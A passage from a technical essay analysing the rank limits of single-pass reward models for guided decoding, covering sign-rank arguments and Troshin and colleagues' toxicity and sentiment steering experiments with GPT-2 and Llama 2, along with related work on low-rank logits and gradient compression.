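where $\delta$ is a small positive number. The selected tokens score $\delta$, and if $\delta$ is small enough all the others score below zero.

In the earlier example of 1,000 confidential files, each file has its own list of people whom a summary may mention. If no list has more than 20 names, 41 dimensions are enough to rank the listed names first in every file, although reproducing the exact rewards could require a rank of 1,000.

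The constant term of the polynomial cancels in the softmax, so $2m$ dimensions suffice for the order alone. At a width of 768, any 384 tokens can therefore be ranked above all the others, and no choice of embeddings can raise that limit. By Radon's theorem, any 770 points in 768 dimensions split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. The smaller group has at most 385 tokens. Because the hulls meet, some weighted average of one group's embeddings equals a weighted average of the other's, and the same weighted averages of their scores are also equal. The tokens in the smaller group therefore can't all rank above those in the larger one. For the film words, each group is a pair of opposite corners of the square.

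The moment curve has even worse numerical problems than the circle. If the tokens are numbered from 1 to 50,257 and the 20 selected ones are at one end, the score at the other end is about $-10^{188}$.

### Rewards that need a high rank even for their signs

If a reward only marks each token as wanted (1) or unwanted (−1), the relevant measure is sign rank, the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries have the same signs as the rewards. By the moment-curve argument, a table with at most $m$ wanted tokens in each row has a sign rank of at most $2m + 1$, so a high sign rank requires rows with many wanted and many unwanted tokens.

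The parity matrix described earlier has such rows. By Forster's 2002 theorem, the sign rank of an $n \times n$ sign matrix is at least $n$ divided by its largest singular value. All singular values of a parity matrix equal $\sqrt n$, so its sign rank is at least $\sqrt n$, or 32 for $n = 1{,}024$. The largest parity matrix that fits in GPT-2's vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, and its bound of 181 is too low to rule out a width of 768.

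Random signs are provably harder. Alon, Frankl and Rödl showed in 1985 that most $n \times n$ sign matrices have a sign rank proportional to $n$. The reason is that a narrow model has too few numbers to produce so many patterns:

1. There are $2^{n^2}$ sign matrices of size $n \times n$.
2. A product of an $n \times d$ matrix and a $d \times n$ matrix has $2nd$ adjustable numbers, and each entry of the product is a polynomial of degree 2 in them.
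3. Warren's theorem limits the number of sign patterns that such polynomials can produce. Here the limit is $(4en/d)^{2nd}$.
4. If $d$ is at most $n/16$, this is a vanishing fraction of $2^{n^2}$, so almost all sign matrices have a sign rank above $n/16$.

For $n = 50{,}257$, that means a sign rank above 3,141. If a separate coin toss decided whether each token was wanted in each context, a single-pass model of width 768 would almost certainly get some signs wrong. A similar count shows that 7,000 contexts are enough for this to happen with GPT-2's full vocabulary.

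The following table compares four rules, each with 1,024 contexts and 1,024 tokens. All have an exact rank of 1,024 (almost surely, for random signs). Rewards are 0 or 1 for the first two rules and −1 or 1 for the others, and the last column treats 0 as −1.

| Rule | Lowest mean squared error at rank 768 | Share of total squared reward missed | Sign rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permitted token | 0.00024 | 25% | 3 |
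| Price within budget | 0.00006 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Parity | 0.25 | 25% | at least 32 |
| Random signs | about 0.013 | about 1.3% | almost surely above 64 |

The mean squared error for one permitted token is about a thousand times smaller than for parity, but only because almost all of its rewards are zero. Relative to the size of the rewards, the two errors are equal. For parity, one of the best fits reproduces 768 rows exactly and fills the other 256 with zeros, so it steers perfectly in three quarters of the contexts and not at all in the rest. Another spreads the error evenly and gets about 4% of the signs wrong, if the errors are roughly normally distributed.

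Random signs have a high sign rank, but at this size a model of width 768 fits them quite well. They become a serious problem only when the number of contexts and tokens is many times the width.

Ordinary text seems to have far more structure than random signs. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) took about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia language models and counted which tokens follow each string throughout the data. Izzo then fitted these distributions with a rank-2,560 table of logits, matching the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The fit used no network, so each string could have whatever hidden state suited it best. The fitted distributions were much closer to the counted ones than those of even the largest trained Pythia models.

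On these strings, the output layer's rank explains little of the models' error, contrary to what Yang and colleagues' hypothesis about the high rank of language would suggest. The evidence is limited, because training involves about 300 billion predictions and Izzo leaves open whether the low-rank fit would remain as good for many more strings. Strings with only one observed continuation are also easy to fit, as the circle construction shows, and a reward could depend on context in ways that next-token frequencies don't.

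### When only the candidates matter

Reward-guided decoding usually needs correct scores for only a few candidate tokens at a time, so the earlier argument about contexts with few observed rewards also applies to these candidates. If there are at most $d$ candidates, their embeddings are linearly independent, and $W$ is invertible, then some hidden state gives them exactly the right rewards, whatever those rewards are.

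The same reasoning applies separately to each context, since each has its own hidden state. With 20 or 50 candidates and a width of 768, a single-pass model could therefore give every candidate exactly the right reward in all contexts at once, even with frozen embeddings. This holds even if the full reward matrix has a rank of 50,000 or a sign rank of 3,000. The other tokens' scores may be very wrong, but those tokens have zero probability.

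This answers the impossibility argument for ordinary guided decoding, provided that the network can compute the right hidden state. The four film words conflict only because the width in that example is 2. Adding the same constant to every score has no effect, so a width of $d$ can handle $d + 1$ candidates, or 769 for GPT-2 Small.

The required hidden state may still be impractically long. For two candidates $v$ and $v'$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

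$$|\hat r(v|x) - \hat r(v'|x)| \le \lVert W^\top h(x)\rVert \cdot \lVert e(v) - e(v')\rVert .$$

The reward gap between two tokens can't exceed the length of $W^\top h(x)$ times the distance between their embeddings. A gap of 0.8 requires a length of at least 0.4 if the embeddings are 2 apart, and at least 16 if they are 0.05 apart. A vector that long magnifies any error in its direction, which can disturb the scores of the other candidates. GPT-2 normalises its final hidden state, which keeps the length of $h(x)$ within a fairly narrow range, so most of the extra length would have to come from $W$. RAD-Q's penalty on the token terms of random tokens discourages such an increase in $W$.

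The difficult cases are tokens with similar embeddings but very different rewards. Digits are a likely example, since "7" and "8" appear in similar contexts but only one may be correct. Personal names are another likely example, when a document permits one and forbids another. A slur and a neutral word for the same group might also have similar embeddings.

Larger sets of candidates can cause the same trouble even when no two embeddings are close. For any coefficients $n_v$ that add up to zero,

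$$\Big|\sum_v n_v\, \hat r(v|x)\Big| \le \lVert W^\top h(x)\rVert \cdot \Big\lVert \sum_v n_v\, e(v)\Big\rVert .$$

If the embeddings of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form an exact parallelogram, their weighted sum with coefficients 1, −1, −1 and 1 is zero, and a model cannot give "king" and "woman" a reward of 1 and the other two 0. If the parallelogram is slightly off, so that the sum has a length of 0.1, the model can give these rewards, but only with a vector of length at least 20.

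The practical difficulty therefore depends on the geometry of the candidates' embeddings. Reward models of the same width could differ greatly in how well they separate the tokens that compete in practice, and reward matrices of the same rank could differ just as much in how often they require that separation.

### Controlling the top of the whole vocabulary

Some methods also depend on the scores of the other tokens. FaRMA's training takes a maximum over a whole row of scores, so one accidentally high score among tens of thousands of tokens would distort the training target. An ordinary language model without a top-$k$ cut-off has the same problem, because it must keep the probability of all unlikely tokens low while getting the likely ones right.

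Basri and Jacobs (2026) study this harder task in *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*. They prove bounds under which even a randomly initialised output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for the top $m$ tokens, for fairly large $m$, and support the bounds with experiments on random and trained matrices. The proof assumes that the matrix entries are random Gaussian numbers and that the $m$ tokens are chosen at random, along with some further simplifying assumptions. Real embeddings are neither random nor independent, and likely next tokens often resemble each other, so the experiments on trained matrices are an important part of the evidence.

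A rough calculation shows why random embeddings work so well. Suppose the embeddings have independent standard Gaussian entries, and let $g$ be the shortest vector that gives each of the $m$ selected tokens a score of exactly 1. Its squared length is about $m/(d - m - 1)$. For $d = 768$ and $m = 30$, that is 30/737, or about 0.041. The other tokens' embeddings are independent of $g$, so their scores are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.20. A score of 1 is almost five standard deviations above the mean, so the chance that any of GPT-2's other 50,227 tokens reaches it is about 2%.

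Multiplying $g$ by a large number then drives the probabilities of all other tokens towards zero. A second, smaller vector can adjust the relative probabilities of the 30 selected tokens because their embeddings are linearly independent. The estimate allows about 30 tokens at GPT-2 Small's width, far fewer than the moment curve's 384, but it doesn't require enormous numbers or a special arrangement of the embeddings.

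Basri and Jacobs also derive upper limits on how many probabilities any trained output matrix can specify. A crude limit is $d$, since $d$ numbers can't set more than $d$ probabilities independently.

Finding the shortest vector requires inverting a matrix that depends on which tokens are selected. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a 2026 blog post, expresses doubt that a trained network would do this and examines what a very small one learns instead. The network has one hidden layer and receives a weighted sum of the embeddings of the tokens it should select. It has to spread the probability evenly over those tokens and give the rest almost none. The vocabulary is much larger than the network's width.

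The solution it learned resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure for checking quickly whether an item belongs to a set:

1. Each token has a small, random-looking set of positions in the hidden layer, which serves as its code.
2. The input adds up the codes of the selected tokens, so positions that several tokens share start with larger values.
3. The hidden layer evens out these values, leaving roughly one common value at every position that any selected token uses and zero elsewhere.
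4. The output layer gives each token a logit according to how many of its positions are switched on. Selected tokens have all of theirs on, so they get the top score.

A filter of this kind never misses a selected token, but it wrongly includes another token if all of that token's positions happen to be switched on. That token then gets a full share of the probability. The trained network behaved this way in tests on random sets of tokens. It usually put almost all the probability on the selected tokens, and in the rare failures it included an extra one.

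The standard formula for Bloom filters indicates how far this could go at GPT-2 Small's width. If each token uses $s$ of $D$ positions and $m$ tokens are selected, the chance that a given other token is wrongly included is about

$$\left(1 - e^{-sm/D}\right)^s .$$

With $D = 768$, $m = 20$ and $s = 27$, this is about one in 100 million. Over the whole vocabulary, there would be one wrong token in roughly 2,000 selections. With 40 selected tokens and the best choice of $s$, there would be about five wrong tokens every time.

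The toy network shows that gradient descent can find a practical way to select a few tokens from a large vocabulary through a narrow output layer. The post offers no evidence that full-sized language models use the same mechanism. The task also leaves out most of what a reward model does, because the network's input already identifies the right tokens, whereas a reward model must infer them from the text.

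## What trained reward models show

Troshin and colleagues trained both designs on the name table, which no matrix of rank 768 fits exactly, and on real toxicity and sentiment labels. They then compared how well the trained reward models steer text. The language models they steered, GPT-2 (2019) and Llama 2 (2023), are old, and later studies on newer models have tested related designs but not the rank limit itself.

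### The name table with a real network

Both networks started as GPT-2 Small and were trained on the table of 1,024 first names and 1,024 last names. RAD-V's mean squared error fell below $5\times10^{-6}$, while RAD-Q's stayed above $10^{-4}$. Troshin and colleagues conclude that RAD-V, unlike RAD-Q, can represent matrices whose rank exceeds its width.

The algebra supports that conclusion, but the two errors alone don't. The table has 524,800 observed entries, of which 1,024 are ones, so a model that predicts zero everywhere has an error of

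$$\frac{1{,}024}{524{,}800} \approx 0.002 .$$

RAD-V's error was about 400 times lower than that, but a matrix of rank 768 can also get an error that low. One such matrix pairs 512 of the names, as in the earlier construction for this table, with $c = 10$. It gets 256 observed entries wrong by 0.1 each, for an error of $2.56/524{,}800$, or $4.9\times10^{-6}$, and its largest prediction for an unseen pair is 10. Allowing predictions as large as 700 lowers the error to about $10^{-9}$. RAD-V's low error therefore doesn't prove that its own matrix had a rank above 768, and the rank limit alone can't explain why RAD-Q did so much worse.

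Frozen embeddings could explain most of it. Troshin and colleagues freeze RAD-Q's embeddings in their experiments generally, but they don't say whether they did so in this test. Suppose they did, and give every first name whatever hidden state suits it best. First name $i$ has $i$ observed rewards. Up to $i = 768$, some hidden state matches them all. After that there are more equations than unknowns, and the best fit misses, on average, a share $1 - 768/i$ of the row's squared rewards, if the embeddings are unrelated to the order of the names. Those squared rewards add up to 1 in each row, so the lowest possible error is about

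$$\frac{1}{524{,}800}\sum_{i=769}^{1{,}024}\left(1-\frac{768}{i}\right) \approx \frac{35.2}{524{,}800} \approx 7\times10^{-5} .$$

A network that has to compute the hidden states from the names would probably have a somewhat higher error than this, and RAD-Q's reported error is in that range.

The penalty on the token terms of random tokens may also have contributed, if it was switched on. It discourages large predictions for unseen pairs, which the very good low-rank fits depend on. A rank-768 matrix that treats the unseen pairs as zeros has an error of about $3\times10^{-4}$ on the observed pairs.

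Troshin and colleagues report only the one table, but two further runs would separate these causes. The first would use 700 names, for which a width of 768 is enough for an exact fit, so any remaining error would come from training. The second would use 1,024 names and trainable embeddings, which would remove the effect of freezing.

It is also unclear how much RAD-Q's error would affect steering. A wrong last name can score as high as the right one only if the squared errors in that first name's row add up to at least 0.5. If the mean squared error was just above $10^{-4}$, this could have happened for at most about a tenth of the first names.

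### Fitting the toxicity and sentiment labels

Troshin and colleagues first analysed the real datasets without a network. They built incomplete reward matrices from the Jigsaw comments (the toxicity data) and the Amazon Polarity product reviews, then used softImpute, a standard matrix-completion package, to find low-rank matrices that fit the observed entries. They set aside one rank for contexts with a single observed next token, so rank 767 in the table below corresponds to a model of width 768.

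| Rank | Mean squared error, toxicity | Mean squared error, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all zeros) | 0.046 | 0.49 |
| 255 | 0.000034 | 0.00034 |
| 511 | 0.0000077 | 0.000097 |
| 767 | 0.00000047 | 0.00000066 |

At rank 767, a typical error is about 0.0007 for toxicity and 0.0008 for sentiment. Even at $\beta = 100$, an error of 0.0007 changes a token's odds by 7%. With a rank of one third of GPT-2 Small's width, the fits miss only about 0.07% of the total squared reward in both datasets.

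These figures appear to be averages over the observed entries. About half the reviews are positive and have label 1, so a table of zeros should have a mean squared error near 0.5 on those entries, which agrees with the 0.49 above. The paper's formal definition of an approximate completion instead divides by the total number of entries. Almost no entries are observed, so nearly any matrix would meet that definition.

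Troshin and colleagues interpret the rank-767 errors as reachable lower bounds on RAD-Q's training error, but neither property is guaranteed. The package isn't guaranteed to find the best fit, so a lower error may be possible. RAD-Q's embeddings are frozen, so it may not be able to reach even the reported errors. An average could also hide large errors in a few contexts. Still, the labels clearly don't require a rank above 768 the way the exact name table does.

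### Measuring the rank of a trained model

A completed matrix may differ from what a network learns, especially in entries where nothing was observed. Troshin and colleagues therefore computed full rows of the trained models' reward matrices. They drew random prefixes from the training texts and scored every token in the vocabulary after each one, which takes 50,257 evaluations per row for RAD-V. They then counted the singular values large enough to distinguish from rounding error. As they added rows, the count tended to stay below the width for both tasks and both designs.

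RAD-Q's low rank is largely a result of its architecture. RAD-V can produce a higher rank, so its low rank is more interesting. It suggests that the token-input model does not use its extra capacity on these tasks.

The method of counting weakens this evidence considerably. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, a singular value $\sigma_k$ counts towards the rank only if

$$\sigma_k > \max(m,n)\,\varepsilon\,\sigma_1 ,$$

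where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $\varepsilon$ is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the computer can store. This is the default in the software libraries NumPy and PyTorch. For 32-bit numbers, $\varepsilon$ is about $1.2\times10^{-7}$. With 50,257 columns and no more rows than that, the threshold is 0.6% of the largest singular value.

The threshold is less strict than it may sound, because rewards between 0 and 1 have a large common level, which makes $\sigma_1$ very large. Suppose each of 10,000 contexts gives a different token a reward of 1 and every other token 0.5. The exact rank is 10,000. The largest singular value is about 11,200, so the threshold is about 67. The other singular values are all 0.5, so the numerical rank is 1. Yet at $\beta = 20$, the favoured token's odds would rise by a factor of 22,000 in every context.

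The measurement shows that RAD-V learned fewer than 768 strong, widespread patterns, but it could easily miss thousands of rare ones, each confined to a few contexts and tokens. Subtracting each row's average before computing the singular values would make the test more sensitive by removing much of the common level, which doesn't affect steering.

### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic text

In the generation experiments, Troshin and colleagues used reward models based on GPT-2 Small to steer GPT-2 Large. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored the continuations. The main measure, taken from the DExperts experiments, is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over prompts. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least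 one continuation that scores above 0.5.

The experiments measured fluency with perplexity and MAUVE. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under the larger model GPT-2 XL, so lower is better. MAUVE compares the guided texts as a group with unguided ones, and values near 1 mean the two groups are similar.

RAD-V was the toxicity model that Deng and Raffel had released. One RAD-Q model learned from the human labels, as RAD-V had. The other was a student that learned to imitate RAD-V's scores, a method called distillation. These are the results with 20 candidate tokens:

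| Model | $\beta$ | Toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-V | 100 | 0.149 | 0.5% | 12.64 | 0.93 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 100 | 0.160 | 1.9% | 12.67 | 0.95 |
| RAD-Q, from labels | 100 | 0.143 | 0.4% | 14.79 | 0.93 |
| RAD-V | 200 | 0.115 | 0.2% | 14.98 | 0.84 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 200 | 0.117 | 0.5% | 15.78 | 0.88 |
| RAD-Q, from labels | 200 | 0.113 | 0.2% | 25.31 | 0.82 |

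Equal values of $\beta$ don't guarantee equally strong steering, because one model may give smaller reward gaps than another. It is fairer to compare models at the same toxicity or the same fluency. At $\beta = 100$, RAD-V and the distilled model have almost the same perplexity. The distilled model's toxicity is 0.011 higher, but its MAUVE score is slightly better.

In the published abstract, Troshin and colleagues describe the two designs as performing on par. This fits the average toxicity, but the toxic rates differ more. At $\beta = 100$, the distilled model produced at least one toxic continuation for about 190 of the 10,000 prompts, compared with about 50 for RAD-V. The rank limit is unlikely to be the cause of this gap, since the label-trained model has the same limit and a toxic rate of only 0.4%.

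The label-trained model loses more fluency. It reaches a toxicity of 0.143 at a perplexity of 14.79, while RAD-V would reach the same toxicity at a perplexity of about 13, by linear interpolation between its two results above. The gap widens at stronger settings. At $\beta = 300$, the label-trained model has a perplexity of 45.8, compared with 24.5 for the distilled one and 19.1 for RAD-V, with toxicity close to 0.1 for all three. The difference between label-trained RAD-Q and RAD-V is much smaller when measured by MAUVE.

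The pattern is much the same with 40 candidates. Troshin and colleagues also scored the texts with an open toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa, because Perspective API changes over time. At $\beta = 100$, the scores were 0.072 for RAD-V, 0.084 for the label-trained model and 0.089 for the distilled one. At $\beta = 300$, the label-trained model scored 0.050, about twice as high as the others, although Perspective API had rated the three nearly equal. Their result tables don't show the spread over repeated training runs, so differences as small as 0.01 are weak evidence that the models really differ.

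### Sentiment and Llama 2

The sentiment task was to continue negative or neutral prompts in a positive way, and a separate classifier judged whether the model had succeeded. Here the distilled model did better than its teacher. The settings below are those at which each model turned about 44% of the continuations of negative prompts positive, with 20 candidates:

| Model | $\beta$ | Positive continuations | Perplexity | MAUVE |
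|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-Q, distilled | 40 | 43.6% | 15.74 | 0.89 |
| RAD-V | 30 | 43.9% | 17.36 | 0.87 |
| RAD-Q, from labels | 50 | 43.2% | 20.11 | 0.85 |

On neutral prompts, the distilled model reached 96.6% positive continuations at a perplexity of 15.7, while RAD-V reached the same share only at a perplexity of 28.4. The label-trained model performed about as well as RAD-V on these prompts, with 96.2% at a perplexity of 23.1, compared with 23.8 for RAD-V.

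A student that copied its teacher perfectly would produce the same results, so the improvement must come from the differences between them. The penalty on random tokens may remove some erratic scores for tokens that rarely occur in reviews. Frozen embeddings may have a similar effect, because they force related words to have related rewards. The training texts also differ, since the teacher learned from product and film reviews and the student only from product reviews.

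For Llama 2, both reward models started from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and a width of 2,048. At $\beta = 100$, the distilled model gave a toxicity of 0.142 and a perplexity of 25.3 when steering the 7-billion-parameter version, and 0.148 and 27.6 when steering the 13-billion-parameter version. Interpolating between RAD-V's results at the same toxicity levels gives perplexities of 25.2 and 27.6, so the two designs are practically equal here.

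Troshin and colleagues also compared the distilled RAD-Q with DExperts on 1,000 of the toxicity prompts. RAD-Q had the better trade-off between toxicity and fluency, even though DExperts uses two models and so has a rank limit up to twice as high. They attribute RAD-Q's advantage to training, because it learns to predict rewards while DExperts learns to predict toxic and non-toxic text. They also cite a contrary result from Han and colleagues, whose work on value-augmented sampling found that a token-input design performed better than a single-pass one.

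### Why imitation may work better than labels

The distilled RAD-Q model did better on sentiment than the label-trained one and produced more fluent text when steering away from toxicity. Both models have the same architecture, width and rank limit, so the difference comes from their training, not from rank.

Troshin and colleagues suggest that conflicting labels are the reason. The label-trained model has to learn the average label for each common opening from many contradictory examples. RAD-V has already learned these averages and returns the same score for an opening every time, so its student trains on consistent targets.

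A difference between the loss functions could also matter. Label training gives later prefixes more weight, as in the original RAD, whereas distillation weights all prefixes equally. Distillation therefore puts more emphasis on short contexts. In a 20-token text, the first prefix has 1/20 of the total weight in distillation and 1/210 in label training, a roughly tenfold difference. Nobody has tested the two explanations separately, which would only require removing the weights from label training.

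Troshin and colleagues train the student on RAD-V's scores only for tokens that occur in the training texts, although RAD-V could score any token after any context. Each text therefore supplies the same entries of the reward matrix as before, with cleaner values. Training the student on RAD-V's scores for other plausible tokens as well would give it information that the labels don't contain.

Distillation also limits what the comparison can show about rank. If RAD-V's scores have few strong patterns, as the numerical ranks suggest, they are easy for the student to fit. The student's success shows that a single-pass model can steer text generation about as well as RAD-V. A true reward of high rank would be harder to fit, and RAD-V may never have learned it.

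### Regularisation and speed

Removing the penalty on random tokens from the distilled model raised the numerical rank of its rewards and made its text slightly less fluent. Troshin and colleagues suggest that the lower rank might explain why the model is more fluent with the penalty. But the penalty also shrinks the token terms directly, and smaller token terms interfere less with the language model, whatever the rank. A model with equally small token terms and a higher rank might be just as fluent. The experiment changes the rank and the size of the token terms together, so it can't show which one matters.

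Troshin and colleagues also timed both designs on a single graphics card and confirmed that RAD-V takes longer per generated token than RAD-Q.

Rashid and colleagues counted how often each method calls the reward model in their summarisation task. With ten candidates, methods that score them one at a time called it nearly 600 times per summary, and FaRMA called it 53 times.

### What toxicity and sentiment can't settle

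Neither task was likely to expose the rank limit, because a width of 768 is in principle enough to represent any rewards for 20 or 40 candidates. The results therefore test whether the network learns useful rewards for those candidates, and only indirectly whether the rank limit matters.

Average scores would also hide rare failures. Suppose RAD-Q couldn't represent the rewards needed for 1% of the prompts, and its toxicity on those prompts was 0.5 higher as a result. The average would rise by only 0.005, less than half the gap between the distilled model and RAD-V at $\beta = 100$. Troshin and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of toxicity need a high rank. Settling that would take a test set of cases likely to need one, such as insults that depend on who is speaking to whom.

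Perspective API, the automatic judge, also has limitations. Jigsaw, the Google unit that published the training comments, develops it too. If both the training labels and the classifier rely mostly on offensive words, a reward model that learned only those words would score well, and its reward matrix would have a low rank.

FaRMA provides some evidence from slightly newer models and different tasks. Besides the summaries described earlier, Rashid and colleagues tested it on dialogue with Pythia, an openly documented family of language models. A FaRMA model the same size as the language model it steered reached an average reward of 1.80 in 5 minutes. The best of the three methods that score every candidate separately reached 1.63 in 31 minutes. With only 50 test prompts and standard errors of about 0.18, the difference in reward could be due to chance, but the single-pass design showed no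 sign of doing worse. A FaRMA model half the size reached 1.41. It had a lower rank limit but also fewer parameters, so the drop can't be attributed to rank.

Kim and colleagues apply a single-pass reward to more recent Qwen and Llama models, but their full decoding rule adds a second signal, the change in the language model's own logits when a neutral instruction replaces the system prompt. Both sets of logits come from the same output layer, so their difference also has rank at most $d$. Good results from the full rule couldn't be credited to the learned reward alone, although either signal can be switched off.

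*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points to a weakness of output-layer rewards that is unrelated to rank. The study compared two ways of scoring complete responses. One computes a single number from the final hidden state after processing the whole response, much as RAD-V does. The other adds up token log probabilities relative to a reference model, which resembles GenARM's reward. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model using six newer language models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

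The log-probability rewards were less accurate when the test responses were paraphrased or translated. In a small controlled test with four models, both kinds of reward model learned to distinguish perfectly between training responses that agreed with a statement and those that disagreed. When the responses were reworded without changing their meaning, the single-number models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the log-probability models fell to about 2%. On unfamiliar subjects, such as mathematics or code after training on general chat, the log-probability models did as well or better. Razin and colleagues attribute the errors on reworded responses to a reliance on specific tokens. If the same reliance occurs in guided decoding, a gap between RAD-V and a label-trained RAD-Q could appear even on tasks whose reward matrix has a very low rank.

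### Low rank in language models' own logits

RAD-V's low numerical rank may owe less to toxicity or sentiment than to the language model from which it started. Before fine-tuning, a token-input reward with a linear output is $\langle w, h(x \oplus v)\rangle$, where $x \oplus v$ is again the context with token $v$ attached, and the logit of the token $z$ that comes after $v$ is $\langle e(z), h(x \oplus v)\rangle$. GPT-2's embeddings should span all 768 dimensions, so $w$ is some weighted sum of them, and

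$$\langle w, h(x\oplus v)\rangle = \sum_z a_z\, z_{\text{LM}}(z|x \oplus v) .$$

The reward for adding $v$ is thus a weighted sum of logits one step later. These logits form a table with a row for each context and a column for each pair of tokens $v$ and $z$. Every column of the reward matrix is a weighted sum of columns of this table, so the reward matrix can't have a higher rank than the table. If the table's rank is low in a pretrained model, a reward model built on it will also have low rank before it is trained on any labels.

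*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* examines tables of this kind, with longer continuations in place of the single token $v$. The largest have 10,000 beginnings of texts and 10,000 continuations, with the logits of the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. The singular values fall off roughly as a power of their position,

$$\sigma_i \approx C\, i^{-\alpha} .$$

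For the open model OLMo 7B, $\alpha$ is about 0.536, and it stays nearly the same in smaller parts of the table. When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the sum of the squared singular values stays bounded however large the table is, so some fixed rank is enough for any given relative error. Below 0.5, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the size of the table.

An exponent so close to 0.5 is weak support for a low rank in the usual sense. If the law held exactly in a table with 10,000 rows, the best fit of rank 500 would fail to capture about a quarter of the total squared logits. In an infinite table, a fit of the same rank would fail to capture about 60%, and reducing that to 10% would take a rank of roughly $4\times10^{13}$. The fixed rank exists but could be far too large to be useful.

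The approximations look better when judged by the probabilities they produce. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token distributions and the fitted ones falls steadily as the rank rises from 5 to 500, at a similar rate for tables of different sizes. The structure is also good enough to generate text. A prompt can be expressed as a weighted sum of unrelated prompts and then continued using only the model's logits for those other prompts. The output was closer to the model's real distribution than the output of an earlier training checkpoint was. Like the toxicity averages, these averages can still hide what happens in rare contexts.

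Before training, OLMo 1B doesn't have this structure. Its exponent is about 0.374, and the low-rank fits become much better early in training, so the structure comes from learning to predict text, not from the architecture. RAD-V begins as a trained GPT-2, so it may inherit much of its low rank from that model. Measuring the numerical rank of the same network with a randomly chosen $w$ and no reward training would test this. If that rank was already below 768, we could learn little about toxicity or sentiment from the measurements on the trained RAD-V.

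Izzo's rank-2,560 fit uses the training data instead of a model's predictions. Most long strings in a training corpus occur only once and so have a single next token, which would have made the test too easy. To avoid this, Izzo sampled equal numbers of strings from different ranges of length and frequency. Together, the 84,000 strings occur about 254 billion times in the data, comparable to the roughly 300 billion predictions in Pythia's training.

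Even so, a good fit was possible for many of these strings, whatever their distributions. With freely chosen embeddings, a width of $2m$ can match any probabilities on any $m$ tokens as closely as one likes, by an extension of the moment-curve argument. The large polynomial lowers the scores of all other tokens, and a second polynomial of lower degree sets the relative probabilities of the $m$ tokens. A width of 2,560 can therefore fit any collection of strings that each have at most 1,280 different next tokens. That construction needs impractically large numbers, but random embeddings of the same width could fit about 100 tokens per string without such large numbers.

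The fit is therefore most informative for strings with hundreds or thousands of different continuations. Izzo found that trained models do especially badly on frequent strings whose next token is hard to predict. A narrow output layer should matter most for these strings, so fitting a low-rank table to them alone would be a stricter test of whether modelling language requires a high rank.

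## Being able to represent a reward and being able to learn it

The rank limit restricts which rewards a single-pass model can produce, even with ideal weights. A trained model can also get rewards wrong because training didn't find suitable weights, even though they exist. A wider output layer might fix errors caused by the rank limit, but fixing errors caused by training requires different data or a different training method.

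One can distinguish a limit on what a model can represent from a failure to learn by comparing the model's training error with the lowest error any matrix of the same rank can reach. That comparison already showed that rank alone can't explain RAD-Q's error on the name table.

### How a narrow output layer compresses gradients

A network learns from gradients, the derivatives of its loss, which backpropagation carries from the output layer to the earlier layers. Godey and Artzi argue that a narrow output layer hampers this process in language models, even when the layer could represent the right answer.

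Suppose that context $x$ continues with token $v$, so that the loss is $-\log p(v|x)$. Its derivative with respect to the logit of token $u$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z(u|x)} = p(u|x) - [u = v],$$

where the bracket is 1 for the observed token and 0 for all others. Every token in the vocabulary has a nonzero error, which makes 50,257 numbers for GPT-2. The hidden state receives only 768:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h(x)} = \sum_u \big(p(u|x) - [u=v]\big)\, e(u).$$

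Errors cancel out in this sum if their weighted embeddings add up to zero. With the film words' embeddings, for example, the gradient is zero if "great" and "awful" should rise and "fine" and "dull" should fall, all by the same amount.

Godey and Artzi used 10,000 web documents to measure how much of the gradient is lost in models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3). Between 95% and 99% of the gradient's norm lay in directions that never reach the hidden state. In OLMo 2 1B, this share hardly changed during training.

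These percentages make the loss look larger than it is. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the surviving part still has 14% to 31% of the original length. A randomly oriented 768-dimensional subspace would keep about $\sqrt{768/50{,}257}$, or 12%, of the length of a gradient over GPT-2's vocabulary. Trained output layers seem to keep little more than that, although they could keep more. In Pythia 1B, fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions captured 70% of the gradient, but capturing 99.9% took up to 30,000 for the largest batches.

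Backpropagation still gives the hidden state the correct gradient, because the lost directions are exactly those in which no change to the hidden state can move the logits. The output embeddings get their own gradients, computed from the errors on all tokens.

The main problem is that a training step can't change the logits in the most useful way. Each step changes the table of logits by a matrix of rank at most $2d$, with up to $d$ from the new hidden states and up to $d$ from the new embeddings. Godey and Artzi prove that the ideal change often has a rank close to the vocabulary size. Their proof centres on contexts that each have one observed next token, different for each context. In the submatrix for these contexts and tokens, the errors are negative on the diagonal and positive elsewhere. Each diagonal entry is larger in magnitude than the rest of its row combined, so the rows are linearly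 independent.

They also compared the two kinds of step on batches of 1,024 tokens. For the same total change in the logits, following the full gradient reduced the loss far more than following the compressed one. But the full-gradient step adjusts each context's logits separately, as if the model were a lookup table. This fits the current batch very efficiently but teaches the network nothing about other texts, so the comparison probably overstates what a better output layer could gain.

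The compressed signal also affects the wrong tokens. In "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907", training should make "Wayne" more likely after "John". In GPT-2 models, the surviving gradient also pushed up "Rooney", "Bruce" and "Detroit", which have some connection with the name Wayne but don't belong in this sentence.

### Eight models with narrowed output layers

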